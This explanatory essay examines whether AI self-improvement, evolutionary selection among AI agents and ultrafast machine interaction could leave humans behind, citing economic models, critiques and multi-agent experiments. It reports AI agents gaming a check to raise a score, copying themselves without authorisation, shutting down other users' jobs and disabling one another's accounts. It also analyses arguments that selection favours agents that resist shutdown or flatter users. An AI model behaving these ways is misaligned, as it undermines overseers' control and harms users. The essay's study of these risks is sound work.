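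The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development puts the gain at ten times a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Another estimate for pretraining, 2.5 times a year in the largest models, would put the threshold at about 18 percent. Because the result depends on which published estimate is used, the calculation can't rule out either outcome.

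*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a less settled answer by splitting the feedback into capability and efficiency. The usual models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Neither can replace the other, because improving efficiency alone leaves research held back by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so each gets less.

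Tadepalli expresses progress in capability and in efficiency as returns, meaning how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

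The 9 percent estimate describes the recent past, while the simulations show where the process leads if recent elasticities persist, so the two results are compatible. The simulations include only the computing power that runs AI researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments or for training new models could still stop the acceleration in runs that count as successes, so 49 percent is best read as the chance that AI labour could replace human labour fast enough.

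### Bottlenecks

An elasticity that is high today can fall when another input becomes scarce. Computing power for experiments is an obvious candidate, because most ideas in AI research fail and researchers have to test them to find out which ones work. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same machines would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but nobody knows how far it could make up for a shortage of computing power. The one attempt to measure this, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

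In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model that hobbyists and professionals already compete to train quickly. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. The agents found their first gains cheaply but levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars, while people kept finding improvements. This was only one run on one task. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, Claude made training code 52 times faster, but it started from code that nobody had optimised.

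Training compute may be a tighter limit than the baseline model allows. Work by Gundlach and colleagues indicates that many recent algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, further gains in *A* add nothing until someone builds more data centres. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have ever larger computers, and an AI system with fixed computing power could look for methods that suit small runs instead.

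Data could also run short. Some researchers think that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering bad text out of a training set brings a large gain, but only once. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, look more promising because AI systems can help make them.

The need for human judgement can also slow self-improvement. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the company's code, the engineers who review code became a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas and new tools than they could pursue. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only ten times faster, though that is still a very large gain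 for a laboratory. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks over time, and it now has Claude check every proposed change to its code for defects.

More capable models earn more revenue, which can pay for the computing power, data and even researchers needed to improve them further. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a version of the condition, which shows that they can carry growth past the threshold when the software loop alone falls short. The economic loops are slower, though, because they depend on building power stations and chip factories. They can also meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

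### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues think progress will probably come in spurts because AI helps with some parts of research more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Progress looks explosive for a while, but even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Some gains are also limited by hardware. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

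Acceleration could also stay confined to certain kinds of work. The paper defines narrow capabilities as those that help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities as those that matter to the wider economy. The condition for acceleration includes only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could get better at improving AI systems ever faster while their usefulness in a hospital or on a building site improved slowly. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep translating into broad skills at close to the present rate.

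Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first, in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Narrow systems might still lead to general advances. If one found a way for models to learn from very few examples, for instance, the gains would spread quickly. So the six links in the argument that humans will be left behind need not hold everywhere at once. Software security might change too fast for people to follow while the building trades hardly changed.

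### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that believers in runaway growth have never justified it. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the hypothesis, considers the possibility of machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad, also a philosopher, is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that runaway growth would follow.

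Growth that looks unstoppable often isn't. In 1960, a well-known model of world population extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad thinks a claim of this kind needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s less than one.
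- **Bottlenecks.** A single step that nobody can speed up is enough to slow the whole process.
- **Physical limits.** Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions.
- **Intelligence lags behind its inputs.** Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

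Thorstad then examines the arguments on the other side. Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than average but helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, calculates the rate of progress by dividing the design effort applied to AI by the difficulty of improving it. His calculation produces an explosion because he assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence while difficulty falls in inverse proportion to it, which is an elasticity of 2 in the terms used above. Bostrom supports the assumption about difficulty by supposing that computers had kept doubling in ability with roughly constant effort, but the effort put into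 chip research rose eighteenfold.

Research does get harder, but that doesn't rule out acceleration. Both economic models above include rising difficulty and still allow acceleration, because the loop itself can supply the extra effort. The chip industry had to hire people to do eighteen times as much research, whereas an AI laboratory may be able to run more and better AI researchers on the computers it already has. Thorstad accepts in a footnote that diminishing returns concern what a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research AI can supply. Whether that supply grows fast enough has to be measured, and current estimates range from below the threshold for acceleration to above it.

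Thorstad's point about linear gains has held up less well. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The linear trend therefore reflects the rating scale as much as the machine's progress. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that had risen exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a measure. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, traces it from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. It has doubled every four to seven months, which means it has grown by a factor of between about three and eight each year. Training compute has grown by a factor of four or five each year, so by this measure ability has roughly kept up with raw computing power.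 But it has grown more slowly than computing power and better algorithms combined, so Thorstad's point still partly holds. Ord cautions that a model that never made mistakes on METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Recent evidence supports Thorstad most on bottlenecks, since Anthropic's reviewers and METR's levelled-off agents are both examples. The physical limits have mattered less so far. Total AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months even as transistors approach atomic size, because companies buy more chips. That growth depends on investors, though, and could end when they lose patience.

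Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the growth would last. The 49 percent figure from Tadepalli's simulations depends on elasticities staying constant at every level of technology, which Thorstad questions. But the argument that humans will be left behind doesn't require machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. A few years of acceleration might be enough, and his 2024 remark that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" does not apply to that more modest claim.

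### Clark's forecast and Anthropic's three futures

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, estimates a 30 percent chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2027, and a chance of over 60 percent by the end of 2028. He told Axios that someone could tell such a system to "make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do so.

Clark's case rests on the trend across many benchmarks. One of them, PostTrainBench, is close to the task he is forecasting. In it, AI agents train small open models further to do better on a set of tests. By April 2026 the best agents scored between 25 and 28 percent, while the versions professional researchers had produced scored 51 percent. Clark thinks that because most AI research is engineering of this sort, a system with little originality could still improve itself, though more slowly.

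Clark doesn't predict an earlier date because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, and in May he saw few signs of it. For example, a Google system that mathematicians tried on about 700 open problems solved 13, and they judged one solution to be of somewhat broader interest. In September, according to Klainerman, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. As many as 10,000 agents reportedly worked on it. Klainerman cautions that a proof can come from a new concept, a clever extension of known methods or sheer computation, and that these support different predictions. Computers can also check results in mathematics. The solution weakens Clark's reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI can choose good research directions where no such check exists.

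Clark says that if the forecast fails, it will have revealed a basic deficiency in present methods that people will have to fix. But the forecast could also fail because of a chip shortage, a new law or a decision by the laboratories to hold back, none of which would reveal anything about the methods.

The forecast also concerns link 1 of the argument, not link 2. A model might train its successor unaided, at great expense, and produce one that is barely better. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can begin while people still do some of the research. A survey that METR published in August 2025 addressed acceleration more directly. Experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20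 percent chance and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Those answers predate most of the evidence in this section, so the same people would probably give higher numbers now.

Anthropic, in the essay that Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, describes three possible futures:

- **The trend stalls.** Good research judgement may not come from more computing power and data, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's models would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.
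- **Gains keep compounding, with people in charge.** AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more, slowed by whatever it has not yet automated.
- **AI systems build their successors.** People move to oversight and checking, and the pace of progress depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

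Anthropic thinks the first scenario, in which progress levels off, is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far stayed on the same upward curve. It believes we are probably heading into the second, and the evidence for that is good, since the second scenario largely describes what the company already reports about itself. The case against the first is weaker, because a curve that will later flatten can look exponential until it does. Anthropic is least sure about the third, in which each model builds the next and small faults could grow from one model to the next. It would like the world to have the option of slowing down before then.

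Even in the third future, Anthropic expects life to change more slowly for most people than for the laboratories, because institutions and physical processes would still set the pace. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, bring an election forward or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". This is plausible for medicine and politics, but such limits offer less protection where change happens entirely in software and reaches everyone at once.

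### How much acceleration the argument needs

Ord expects that an explosion, if it comes, will probably pass through phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off.

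Link 2 only has to supply a high speed, which doesn't require any elasticity to exceed 1. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve. The world would then go through a decade of progress each year. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule would publish it after twenty years' worth of change at the old pace, and the systems it was written for would be long gone.

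The important comparison is between how fast the systems change and how fast people can absorb the changes, and people can already fall behind. In its first weeks in use, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in the world's most important software. Finding flaws used to be the slow part of defending this software, but people can't yet fix them as fast as the model finds them.

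## How competing AI systems could form an ecology

People who argue that humans will be left behind expect many very capable AI systems, though rapid progress alone could produce just one. In 2012 Schmidhuber argued that once a recipe for self-improving AI is public, users will give it many conflicting goals, and which of the resulting systems spread will then depend on physics and the available resources. A system whose goal leads it to acquire more computers will have more of them next year than one whose goal does not, even if their makers would have preferred otherwise.

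This argument is based on selection. Biologists have identified the conditions selection requires, so we can check whether AI meets them and work out how fast the process would run.

### Three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applied them to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023):

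- Variation: the members of a population differ.
- Inheritance: new members resemble the ones they came from.
- Differential copying: some variants spread more than others because of how they differ.

None of these mentions genes, and AI can meet all three at several levels.

| | Variation | Inheritance | Differential copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Training data and methods differ | Developers adapt an old model or train a new one on its output | Customers run some models more than others |
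| Agents | Tools, memories and goals differ | People or agents edit an existing agent's code | Users install some agents and delete others |
| Prompts | Wording differs | People and agents reuse text with small changes | Some texts go viral |

AI systems can inherit features without one system producing another. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits a good deal, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Features can also pass between rivals, as when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

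Changing one number in the prompt can be enough to make copies of the same AI model behave differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared limited resources and could complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, the groups completed 6 jobs on average. They completed about 5 when all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and more than 7 when each agent saw a different number.

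To see how fast selection works, suppose that 99 percent of the agents in a population are of one kind and 1 percent are of another, and that users copy the rarer kind 10 percent more in each generation. The ratio of rare to common starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. The two kinds are equally common after *n* generations, where 1.1 multiplied by itself *n* times equals 99:

*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

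| Generation | Share of the rarer kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

The newcomer is easy to overlook for the first half of its climb, and how long that lasts depends on the length of a generation. If users copy and edit a prompt every day, 48 generations take seven weeks. A laboratory that releases a new model every three months would need 12 years. Hendrycks imagines that several AI generations could pass within minutes. That is plausible for prompts and agent code, but not for large models as long as training takes weeks or months.

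The example also assumes that the advantage never changes. A sales trick stops working when customers learn to recognise it. If conditions change every 20 generations, a variant with a 10 percent advantage will lose that advantage before it can take over. The fast-changing niches that Schmidhuber predicts would make the population harder for people to follow, but they would also weaken the selection that is supposed to shape it.

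People can also cancel the advantage. If they find and delete one in eleven of the rarer agents in each generation, the ratio stops growing, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If they delete more than that, the rarer kind dies out. Much of the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is about whether people could and would do this.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken safety measures. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He means that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat them both.

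He illustrates this with companies that give their agents different rules. Some tell an agent never to break the law, while others only tell it not to get caught, or to accept the risk when the fines are smaller than the profits. The less scrupulous agents may seldom break the law, but they have illegal options as well as all the legal ones. They will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy them. By similar reasoning, competition favours agents that are hard to switch off, since an owner who wants to save money will first remove the ones that nothing depends on. It also favours agents that only seem useful, because users reward answers they believe to be right.

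Hendrycks's historical evidence is about transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Its successors learned for themselves, played better and could learn more games, but their makers understood them less. Language models continued the trend. This is good evidence that competition can make developers give up a safety property they would have liked to keep. It is weaker evidence that competition makes AI systems selfish, since an opaque chess program is no more likely than a transparent one to resist its owner.

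Some of this gap is easy to miss because the definition is so broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret. Selection for selfishness in this broad sense is already easy to find, but that doesn't mean selection will produce systems that deceive people or cling to power.

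### Breeders and owners

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because for generations people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. For Boudry and Friederich, the key factor is who controls reproduction, and with AI it is still people. OpenAI decided what to build when it made GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses what gets reproduced.

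Boudry and Friederich add that AI differs from living things in how new variants arise. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, so they can make large, deliberate improvements, and they borrow ideas freely from other companies' systems. Boudry and Friederich think this mixes the lines of descent so much that selection has little effect. Their point about foresight is a good one, but borrowing may help selection rather than weaken it. Bacteria swap genes between lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. AI agents can swap methods too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real security incident in which agents used techniques that other agents had posted on a shared message board.

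Breeding doesn't guarantee safety either, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Breeders also face a harder problem, because they can select only for what they can observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour in tests, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check to raise its score is a small example of how tests can mislead a breeder.

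Boudry and Friederich argue that only an already selfish AI would pretend to be tame while people were choosing between systems, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and correcting the trend. That is a fair reply to the worry about a scheming machine, but misleading behaviour can also build up without any scheming if users keep preferring the assistant that flatters them a little more. Darwin called something similar unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. The market for AI resembles this more than it resembles deliberate breeding.

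Duplicating a program costs almost nothing, but running the copy also takes chips and electricity, which somebody owns and pays for. An AI variant can't grow to half the population unless owners give it half the machines. For now, then, owners decide which variants spread, but not necessarily with care, since a company may be glad to pay for an agent that is profitable and slightly dishonest. Owners also can't control copies they haven't noticed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They say this is not yet a result of evolution, but it would allow evolution outside human control to begin.

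Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started this exchange with a paper in April 2026, whose abstract The Living Library reprinted. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry and his critics agree that the ecosystem kind would be very dangerous but disagree about how close it is. The critics want central human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. Such control seems hard to extend to models that anyone can already download and modify.

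Selection can also favour cooperation. Animals help their relatives, and they help others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI far more capable than they are. People are not an AI's relatives, and returning favours works only while each side has something the other needs. People now control nearly everything an AI system needs, including the chips, the power supply and the legal right to operate. While that is true, being useful and obedient is a good way for a system to spread. Hendrycks's argument is therefore weakest today and gets stronger as people hand over control of those resources.

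The evolutionary argument is one reason to worry about self-preserving machines. Another is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. Boudry (Quillette, 2026) considers this argument more contested than the evolutionary one, because selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in cells. But this argument applies even to a system without competitors, so a world with only one AI would not necessarily be safer.

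### One system or many

Hendrycks expects there to be many AI systems, because AI agents are already spreading gradually, many can work in parallel, and armies, companies and private users want different things from them. The opposing view is that the first system to improve itself fast enough would leave the others so far behind that competition would end.

Which of these happens depends partly on whether progress accelerates. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path a year apart, and the leader's first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes one year. When the leader completes that doubling, it is twice as efficient as its rival. If every doubling takes a year, it stays twice as efficient. In the weaker feedback loop from the previous section, where the elasticities add up to 0.8, progress slows, and by its tenth doubling the leader is only about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival.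 In the stronger loop, where they add up to 1.12, each year brings more progress than the last, so the same one-year lead makes the leader 4 times as efficient by its tenth doubling and about 19 times as efficient by its twentieth.

This calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs, publish papers and study one another's products, which shortens the gap. Schmidhuber goes furthest by assuming that the recipe for self-improvement is public. Much of his conclusion depends on this assumption, but a company that found a working recipe would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Even a public recipe would spread power only to those with the computers to use it.

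A system with a technical lead would dominate only if it or its owners turned that lead into control over things that others need, such as chips, energy or military force, before the others caught up or joined forces. Rivals might also agree to divide resources instead of fighting over them. If the agreement held, selection between them would weaken or stop, and the systems would act much like a single system. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competition he describes, though he thinks it would have to be on a scale the world has never seen.

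Both pictures can also be true at once. Genewein and colleagues list four routes to superintelligence, including large groups of agents and recursive self-improvement, and stress that several may happen at the same time. A dominant company could run millions of specialised agents that compete for its computing power. They would count as one system rather than many only if the company could still decide which agents to keep.

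### Moltbook and Spore.fun

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and drafted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Most of the behaviour that made headlines probably came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were under human influence. The agents' software activates them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts at regular intervals scores close to 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign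 of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent looked autonomous, 55 percent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena on the site to the agents that started them, and none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent.

Timing is only indirect evidence of whether an agent is acting on its own. An unreliable server can make an autonomous agent look erratic, and an agent that posts on schedule may be repeating what its owner told it to write. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown that reset every agent's login. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 88 percent had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall. This is consistent with their owners running them closely, but a person had to log each agent back in, so an early return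 may only mean that the owner was paying attention.

The population was also smaller than it looked. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents above two million and describes the site as running without human users. That can't be true of the early weeks, when a security flaw let people post as any agent.

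The agents didn't form much of a society either. About 94 percent of comments answered a post directly instead of continuing a conversation, and four accounts wrote almost a third of all comments until the site intervened. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) shows that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may have been "largely a thin simulacrum" of how people behave online.

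Selection on Moltbook, if there was any, acted more on text than on agents. About a third of all messages were copies of viral templates, so some texts spread much better than others. Three-quarters of the agents that had first looked autonomous were absent from the later data. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans* (2026). TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that a Meta executive praised it for letting agents verify their identities and connect "on their human's behalf", which describes agents that serve people rather than a society of independent machines.

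Spore.fun, an online experiment that began in 2024, is closer to biological evolution because its agents have offspring. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent has a cryptocurrency token and can produce two new agents when the token's total market value passes a threshold. Agents that perform badly die out. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) emphasises that selection here comes from markets and online attention instead of a benchmark fixed in advance. But humans also influence the process, much as dog owners influence breeding. By buying tokens, they help decide which agents reproduce, and those who own the parent's tokens vote on its offspring's traits. Unlike dog owners, they may mainly want the token's price to rise.

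### When well-behaved agents work together

Breeders who test agents one at a time may not learn how a group will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same programming jobs, with every agent running the same Claude model. In one job, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying under the cost limit.

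The teams' programs were usually less safe than the single agents'. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model on one job is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on another.

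Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when many could deal with it. Coders in a team kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage, but they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

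Those teams shared a goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different user, and all the users needed the same limited resource. The study compared these teams with a single agent that served every user. In one test, the users were researchers sharing an overnight computing budget. The single agent, running Claude Opus 5, achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. Larger teams often failed to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, two-thirds of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen.

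GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total than sessions without it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company that kept whichever agents got the best group results could end up selecting for agents that shut down other users' jobs. In a separate Anthropic experiment, three Claude agents with incompatible instructions worked on the same software project without knowing about one another, and they went as far as disabling one another's accounts.

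Simple rules repaired much of the damage. In a simulated clinic where each urgent patient had an agent, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84 percent. Assistants ordering food or booking trips for a group did better when the platform stopped them from paying until they had read their messages. Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to impose such rules where agents from different owners happen to interact.

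### What a self-sustaining ecology would need

None of these populations is close to sustaining itself. To do that, AI systems would have to obtain their own computing power, make copies that inherit useful changes, and keep running after people lost interest. The teams did no copying, and researchers started and ended every session. Spore.fun has a form of inheritance, but it depends on people buying tokens. The AI Village, which Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gave agents computers, memory files and a group chat and ran for over a year, but people set it up and gave the agents their shared goal. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) proposes a more direct test: releasing agents with no fixed objective into the real economy and online world to see whether they persist and adapt.

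An AI ecology can matter without sustaining itself, because companies can pay to keep it running. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will come to consist only of agents, where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Interactions between agents could then outnumber those involving people. People would still own the machines and could switch agents off, but doing so might be expensive.

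There is no agreed way to tell when people are losing control of such an ecology. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and open evolution until somebody defines it in measurable terms. They propose assessing whole deployments for this risk, including both the model and the software around it. One basic measurement would be how many agents are still running a month after their owners stop paying attention. On Moltbook, an agent whose owner missed the February reset could not log back in.

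## Machines that interact faster than people can respond

Competing programs already trade on stock exchanges, and the exchanges record almost every trade to a fraction of a second. Electronic trading is therefore the best-documented case of machines interacting too fast for people to intervene, which is half of what link 4 predicts. The first trader to notice a mispriced share takes the profit, so traders compete on speed. Around 2012 one company was laying a transatlantic cable to save traders 5 milliseconds, and another was launching a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a second. A person usually needs about a second to notice a danger and react. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

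### Crashes that last less than a second

Those comparisons come from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), which *Scientific Reports* published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. The team searched share prices from several exchanges, recorded to the millisecond, between January 2006 and February 2011. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times before rising and lost more than 0.8 percent in total in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern with the price rising. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

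Johnson and colleagues argue that the market behaves differently on timescales shorter than human response time. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the number of events by the same factor. Price changes over longer periods follow the same pattern. The pattern broke down when the researchers included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

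They explain this with a model in which many traders compete, each with a few strategies. All the traders see the same record of the last *m* price moves, and each uses whichever of its strategies has done best lately. The market has 2^(*m*+1) strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, and most of the buying and selling cancels out. If there are far fewer strategies than traders, many traders end up using the same strategy by accident and all buy or sell at once. Very fast programs have to be simple and can't use much past information, so *m* is small, there are few strategies, and crowding is severe.

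Suppose 1,000 traders have two strategies each. If they look back ten moves, the market has 2,048 strategies, about two for every trader. If they look back three moves, it has 16, and more than 60 traders share each one on average. By the model's formulas, looking back three moves instead of ten makes typical price swings six to nine times larger.

The model shows how simple programs could cause a crash that nobody intended, but it doesn't include clock time or people. Johnson and colleagues connect it to speed only by arguing that fast programs must be simple, and they had no data on who made the trades.

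### Market rules, large orders and thin markets

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the market's rules instead. American shares trade on 13 public exchanges and many private venues. Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at different prices, and federal rules protect only the best price in each book. A trader in a hurry to sell can use an intermarket sweep order to take the best bid on every exchange and send the remaining shares to one of them. Those shares then sell at worse and worse bids, even if other exchanges have better ones further down their books.

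Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from the four most volatile months of the same period. Sweep orders started 68 percent of them. Another 5 percent began when an exchange routed an ordinary order under the same rules, and 28 percent fitted neither description. In one case, on 7 October 2008, 58 trades pushed Goldman Sachs shares down 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price immediately returned to its earlier level. All but the first trade were marked as sweep-order trades.

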